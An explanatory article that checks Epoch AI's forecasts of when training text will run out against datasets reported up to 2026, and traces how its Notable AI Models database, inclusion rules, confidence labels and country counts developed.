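Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7× a year, or 0.57 orders of magnitude, more than twice the 2022 rate. The added small datasets probably explain some of the difference, because they lower the earlier part of the trend line and make it steeper. The largest datasets, which are the ones that matter for predicting when developers will run out of text, have grown much more slowly. Google's translation system GNMT used 3.9 × 10^11 words in 2016, and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 3.6 × 10^13 tokens in April 2025, which implies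 growth of only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

### The 2022 forecast

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, October 2022) compared the growth of datasets with an estimate of how much text existed. It put the stock of high-quality text, the kind developers usually trained on, at 9 × 10^12 words, with a range of 4.6 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^13. The largest dataset by then had about 2 × 10^12 words, and datasets were doubling every 15.8 months.

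A simple calculation gives the date when one dataset would need the whole stock:

doublings needed = log₂(9 × 10^12 / 2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2

time needed = 2.2 × 15.8 months ≈ 34 months

Counting 34 months from October 2022 gives August 2025, but the paper's median was mid-2024. The starting date probably accounts for the difference. The largest dataset belonged to FLAN, a Google model from autumn 2021, and 34 months after that is mid-2024. With the same start, the low and high stock estimates give early 2023 and late 2025, close to the paper's interval. The stock was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, but this adds only about three months.

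The researchers made another projection from compute, using the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Since training compute C is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the best dataset size D for a given amount of compute is:

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much data. The summary of *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave dates from both projections, with 90 percent intervals.

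| Stock | From past dataset growth | From projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The two methods nearly agree for high-quality text, because the crossing was so near, but differ by eight years for the other two stocks. The researchers had also spent less time on the image stock and considered their estimate of it a lower bound.

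The summary's main finding was that high-quality text would run out before 2026. But Villalobos and colleagues said that their conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions" that data use and production would continue on trend and that nobody would find major ways to learn more from less data. In a poll, Epoch's staff gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The dates are therefore better read as estimates of when data use would catch up with supply if both trends continued than as a prediction that progress would stop.

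### Why the date moved to 2028

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues revised the paper. The new median was 2028, and Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gave an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. The revision estimated the stock from the size of the web:

text on the indexed web = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

If Google's index has 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, it contains about 4.4 × 10^14 tokens. The paper's median is slightly higher, at 5.1 × 10^14, because it combines a range of values for each input. The researchers then assumed that 10 to 40 percent of the text was good enough to use, and that training on it several times was worth up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the text is usable and repeated training is worth four times as much text, the effective stock is about 4 × 10^14 tokens, which matches the paper's figure.

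The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10^13 tokens. Epoch AI gives two reasons why later estimates were higher. The 2022 estimate had assumed a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models could learn from the same text several times without much loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

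A faster growth rate for training datasets offset part of this. The revision used 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, estimated from about 80 large language models, while the 2022 forecast had used about 0.23. Starting from the 1.5 × 10^13 tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, datasets would reach the size of the stock in early 2028 at the new rate and in 2030 at the old one.

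The date also depends on how developers use their compute. They often "overtrain" models, using fewer parameters and more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that the text would run out in 2027 if developers used five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and in 2025 if they used a hundred times the recommended number.

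### Testing the forecasts against later datasets

The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Epoch AI's list. The 2026 figures come from the developers' reports: *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 trillion |
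| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 2026 | 20.7 trillion, including synthetic text |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | more than 32 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion, about an eighth of them multimodal |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion, from 13.7 trillion distinct tokens |

The 2022 forecast was fairly accurate about how fast training datasets would grow. In March 2024, DBRX, a model from the software company Databricks, used 9 × 10^12 words, equal to the estimated stock and within months of the predicted date. Continuing the 2022 trend to September 2026 gives 2.8 × 10^13 words, or about 35 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 45 trillion tokens that month, so the largest disclosed dataset grew slightly faster than forecast.

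The estimate of the usable stock of text was too low. Datasets reached the estimated limit when projected, then kept growing. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about 2.9 × 10^13 words, three times the central estimate and well above the top of its range.

That comparison may overstate the error, because most developers report how many tokens a model processed, including repeats, while the 2022 estimate covered only distinct English text. Some newer datasets also include other languages, images or text written by AI models. According to Beam's report, Reflection had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, of which 1.7 trillion were web text in languages other than English. The remaining 12 trillion are equivalent to about 9.6 × 10^12 words, very close to the 2022 estimate of the whole stock. Good text was scarce enough that Reflection found it worthwhile to repeat the material it valued most,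 going through its code 2.3 times on average and its science and mathematics text 2.1 times.

But Beam's dataset is what one company chose to keep, and a different filter would have kept a different amount. Reflection found that a standard set of web filters would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in its technical web text, about 1.8 trillion in all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes experiments in which unfiltered web text produced better models than filtered versions of the same text, but only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The experiment that used the least compute drew on a pool of 670 million tokens, so the result may not hold for trillions. If it does, the stock of usable text grows with the size of the model and can't be given as a single number.

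Web data also suggests a larger stock. The 2024 paper estimated that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of that is usable, Common Crawl alone provides 13 to 52 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate for all high-quality text in 2022.

The 2024 forecast seems to have erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating how fast training data would grow. At the forecast rate, the record would have risen from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 120 trillion by September 2026. The actual record was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion, which implies growth of about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since Llama 3, roughly half the forecast rate. These figures count repeated tokens because the forecast's estimate of the available stock, 4 × 10^14 tokens, also allows for repetition. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about 11 percent of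 that stock, and at the current pace developers would not use it up until about 2031.

Epoch AI's list contains one dataset far above the forecast trend. It gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, when the trend gives about 47 trillion. But the 150 trillion appears to be inferred from the model's estimated compute, so it is weak evidence. Developers may have trained the largest closed models on more text than any model in the table. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, for example, were released without dataset sizes.

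## How the dataset became the Notable AI Models database

The dataset began as a shared Google Sheet. In early 2022 its compilers added an interactive graph on a website called ml-progress, and that spring they formed Epoch AI to continue the work. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* gives April as the founding date. The group announced its launch on June 23, and the announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum four days later, according to the forum's *Epoch AI* page.

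Epoch AI named seven founders in its announcement. Six had written the 2022 compute paper together, and the seventh, Edu Roldán, was a software engineer. By early 2023 the group had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time positions, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues (2023) announced the first big expansion on October 25, 2023, in *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*. They reported adding 240 language models and 170 compute estimates in six months. In the full announcement, Epoch AI counted over 700 notable models in total, including new entries for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. It also claimed that training datasets had grown "by billions of times", from 200,000 words to 1.9 trillion, but those figures give a factor of only about ten million.

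On January 22, 2024, Epoch AI replaced the Google Sheet, which the project was outgrowing, with Airtable, an online database service. It called the collection the Epoch AI Database. The old sheet, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), is still online but marked as deprecated. It lists 20 contributors, up from nine in February 2022.

In June 2024 Epoch AI opened a "Data on AI" hub containing Notable AI Models, with over 800 entries, and a separate collection of over 180 large-scale models. It now defined large-scale models as those trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, so that readers could compare them with the thresholds in AI regulation. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the next major change came on July 22, 2025, when the documentation expanded from notable models to every model on record. The whole collection, now called Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025),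 includes models that staff came across while studying other subjects, such as AI for biology.

| Date | Name | Size |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Parameter Counts in Machine Learning | 139 systems |
| February 2022 | Parameter, Compute and Data Trends | 123 systems with training compute |
| October 2023 | Parameter, Compute and Data Trends, expanded | over 700 notable models |
| June 2024 | Notable AI Models | over 800 notable models |
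| June 2026 | Data on AI Models | 3,545 models of all kinds |
| Later in 2026 | Data on AI Models | 3,731 models, 1,128 of them notable |

The last count comes from Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's columns. Much of the apparent growth since 2024 comes from counting models that are not notable. The number of notable models has risen by only about 40 percent.

### How the work changed

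By early 2024 the project had a database manager, Robi Rahman, who reviewed entries from contractors and the public. Epoch AI also paid a bounty to people who identified missing systems.

A new entry needed only a name and a publication date. Reviewers checked whether its numbers looked reasonable, for example whether the model had used far more compute than others from the same year, but they did not have to redo the calculations. This check should catch a misplaced exponent, but it is less likely to catch an error that moves a model closer to the trend.

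Airtable also let Epoch AI link the main table to others covering chips, hardware prices, benchmark results and organizations. Standard names for organizations matter because a count by company will be wrong if some Google models are listed under "Google Inc" and others under "Google Research".

Combining data on models with hardware prices made it possible to study costs. For *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues collected 142 prices for 24 types of chip and matched them to the chips and training times of frontier models. They estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in hardware use and energy, the most of any publicly announced model at the time.

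Epoch AI now runs an automated weekly search for new models through Google's programming interface, and a script updates citation counts each month. The counts originally came from Google Scholar, which stopped allowing automated queries, so Epoch AI switched to Semantic Scholar. The two services can count the same paper's citations differently, so the switch alone could have moved some papers across the threshold for notability. Epoch AI also uses a language model to classify the number format used in training. The model made errors on 4 percent of 192 test cases.

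According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add entries almost every day but often fill in harder details, such as training compute, later. Prominent models usually appear within days or weeks, while others can take months. The most recent part of any graph is therefore incomplete and overrepresents prominent models.

### What the database covers

On June 13, 2026, only 215 of the database's 3,545 models dated from before 2010, according to *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's selection rules page. Coverage is best for models since 2018, with 1,801 language entries and 536 vision entries, compared with 131 and 152 for 2010 to 2018. The early entries come mostly from textbooks and reviews, not from a systematic search, so five years of growth have made the trend before 2010 little more certain.

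Many entries are also incomplete. Of the 3,731 models in the later count, 64 percent have a parameter count and 38 percent have a training compute figure. Only 225 have a training cost, and 63 have the standard measure of hardware utilization. A graph of compute therefore omits more than half of the database, and the omissions depend heavily on what developers chose to publish.

Epoch AI also defines frontier models inconsistently across its pages. It uses the top five models by training compute at release in the guide to the columns, but the top ten in the overview and on the main page. The choice hardly affects the growth rate, which was almost the same under both definitions in the 2024 re-analysis, but it changes how many models are labeled frontier.

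### New tests of notability

Notability used to be the main condition for inclusion in the dataset. It is now a label on about 30 percent of the entries, and the criteria for it have changed.

| Test | 2022 compute paper | Guide of early 2024 | Documentation of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 5,000 |
| State of the art | significant improvement | improvement on a recognized benchmark | best model for a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognized benchmark |
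| Use | deployment in an important setting | significant use | over one million monthly users |
| Training cost | no test | no test | over $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model if that is more |
| Staff judgment | for systems from 2020 on | no separate test | any model that staff consider equally notable |

Historical importance counts in all three versions. Epoch AI has also defined a recognized benchmark as one with at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue.

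It is unclear how consistently Epoch AI applies the new citation threshold. In July 2026, the database's main page, which summarizes the rules, still listed the threshold as 1,000. The cost test is older, as Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* page already listed high training costs among the criteria when the database had just over 800 notable models.

Raising the citation threshold mostly removes older models. Suppose there are 60 notable models from 2018 and 60 from 2025, and 20 of the 2018 models qualify only because their papers have between 1,000 and 5,000 citations. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 would remove those 20 but almost none from 2025, because hardly any 2025 papers have had time to collect even 1,000 citations. The number of notable models would then seem to have grown by half, from 40 to about 60, only because the threshold changed.

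The effect on the compute trend is harder to predict. If the models that drop out used less compute than others of their time, removing them raises the early part of the trend line and makes growth look slower. The cost test tends to make growth look faster, because it can add only recent models that used a lot of compute. Cottier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017, cost about $600,000, far less than the outside estimate of $35 million cited in the 2022 compute paper. On their figures, no model from 2017 or earlier would pass the test. Many expensive models also qualify by advancing the state of the art, so the test may not add many.

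Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training costs show how the choice of models can change a trend. Across 45 frontier models, costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. When they left out models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, 23 models remained and growth rose to 2.9× a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, costs would reach $1 billion in late 2026 at the slower rate and in early 2026 at the faster one. The choice of models may not explain the whole difference, because Google does not sell TPUs and the researchers had to estimate what they cost to make, whereas the prices of other chips include the seller's markup.

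Anyone comparing new results with old ones can partly correct for the rule changes, because the database records which criteria each notable model met. It also records citation counts, but for only 40 percent of all models.

### Confidence labels and company secrecy

The database now labels its entries "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", with corresponding 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 in either direction.

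These ranges look much worse than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues expected in 2022, but their statement was about most estimates, not 90 percent of them. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the labels imply the following:

| Label | 90% interval | Share within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | about 70% |
| Likely | factor of 10 | about 38% |
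| Speculative | factor of 30 | about 26% |

The old claim and the new label roughly agree for well-documented models, but the claim fails for the other two groups. Each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure for a "Likely" model may be more certain than its label suggests.

Before June 2024, the labels described the evidence behind an entry. "Confident" meant that every input came from the developers or another relevant source, and "Speculative" meant that the estimate relied on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI then redefined the labels as numerical ranges.

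The width of the range depends largely on what a company publishes. Meta disclosed both the chip time and the training data for Llama 2-70B, so Epoch AI could estimate its compute in two ways. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23, which is 9 percent higher.

OpenAI published neither for GPT-4. Epoch AI relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training, and it cites the model as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. A factor of 30 in each direction turns the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP into a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. Annual growth in training compute since GPT-3 could therefore have been anywhere from 1.3× to 15×. This makes the close match between GPT-4 and the projections in the 2024 re-analysis even weaker evidence than it first appears.

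Some companies disclose so little that Epoch AI has to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose training compute is known. It then estimates how much compute would normally produce the model's scores and combines this with whatever is known about the developer's hardware. The method works best when the models are about equally efficient. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch AI used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

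An estimate of this kind cannot serve as evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because the method assumes it. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude such entries from studies of that question and records the estimation method so that they can identify them. Studies of efficiency have a similar problem. If a company gets the same scores with half the compute, this method will overestimate the compute and miss the improvement.

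### Who uses the figures

Besides Our World in Data and The Economist, Epoch AI lists Time, Anthropic, the OECD and the Brookings Institution among the users of its data. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* page, which drew on the database in late November 2026, separates compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. It counts the few models with no recorded method as estimated.

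The AI Index, an annual report on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, also uses the data. Epoch AI worked with Stanford on the training costs in the 2024 edition. The Index also counts notable models by country, and the *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 from US institutions in 2024.

The country counts have attracted the most attention in South Korea, whose government wants it to be one of the world's top three countries in AI. The Korea Times (2026) described Epoch AI's list as a benchmark for the competitiveness of countries and companies. South Korea had no notable models in the 2024 Index, a result that The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* called humiliating. The next edition included one, EXAONE 3.5 from LG AI Research. The company wrote in *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"*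 that the listed models had undergone rigorous evaluation and that researchers had judged them outstanding. That overstates the label's meaning, since a model can also qualify by having enough users or costing enough to train.

The 2026 Index, published on April 13, initially listed five notable South Korean models from 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. South Korea's science ministry complained of omissions and asked for another check. Ten days after publication, it announced that Stanford would raise the South Korean count to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. By June, 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, was citing the Index for 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean.

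All three totals had risen, although they covered a year that was already over. The American and Chinese totals rose by 18 and 17 percent, which could mean that the April figures missed models added late. South Korea's rose by 60 percent, probably in part because of the ministry's request. Other governments might also find missing models if they looked. EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* still used South Korea's original total of five in November 2026.

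The count also depends on what the compilers treat as a separate model. Four of the eight models DigitalToday listed belong to LG's EXAONE family. Under Epoch AI's rules, the database normally includes the version of a model that used the most compute, but it can include other versions that are notable in their own right. A company that releases several specialized versions can therefore add more to its country's total than one that puts the same effort into a single model.

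Neither Korean report on the correction mentions Epoch AI, and both treat the matter as one between the ministry and Stanford. Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, told the Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*, that the Index does not give countries an overall rank and that a country's place depends on the measure. In Sajadieh's view, South Korea was among the leaders in patents, chips and hardware, but its Korean-language models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks that the Index follows.
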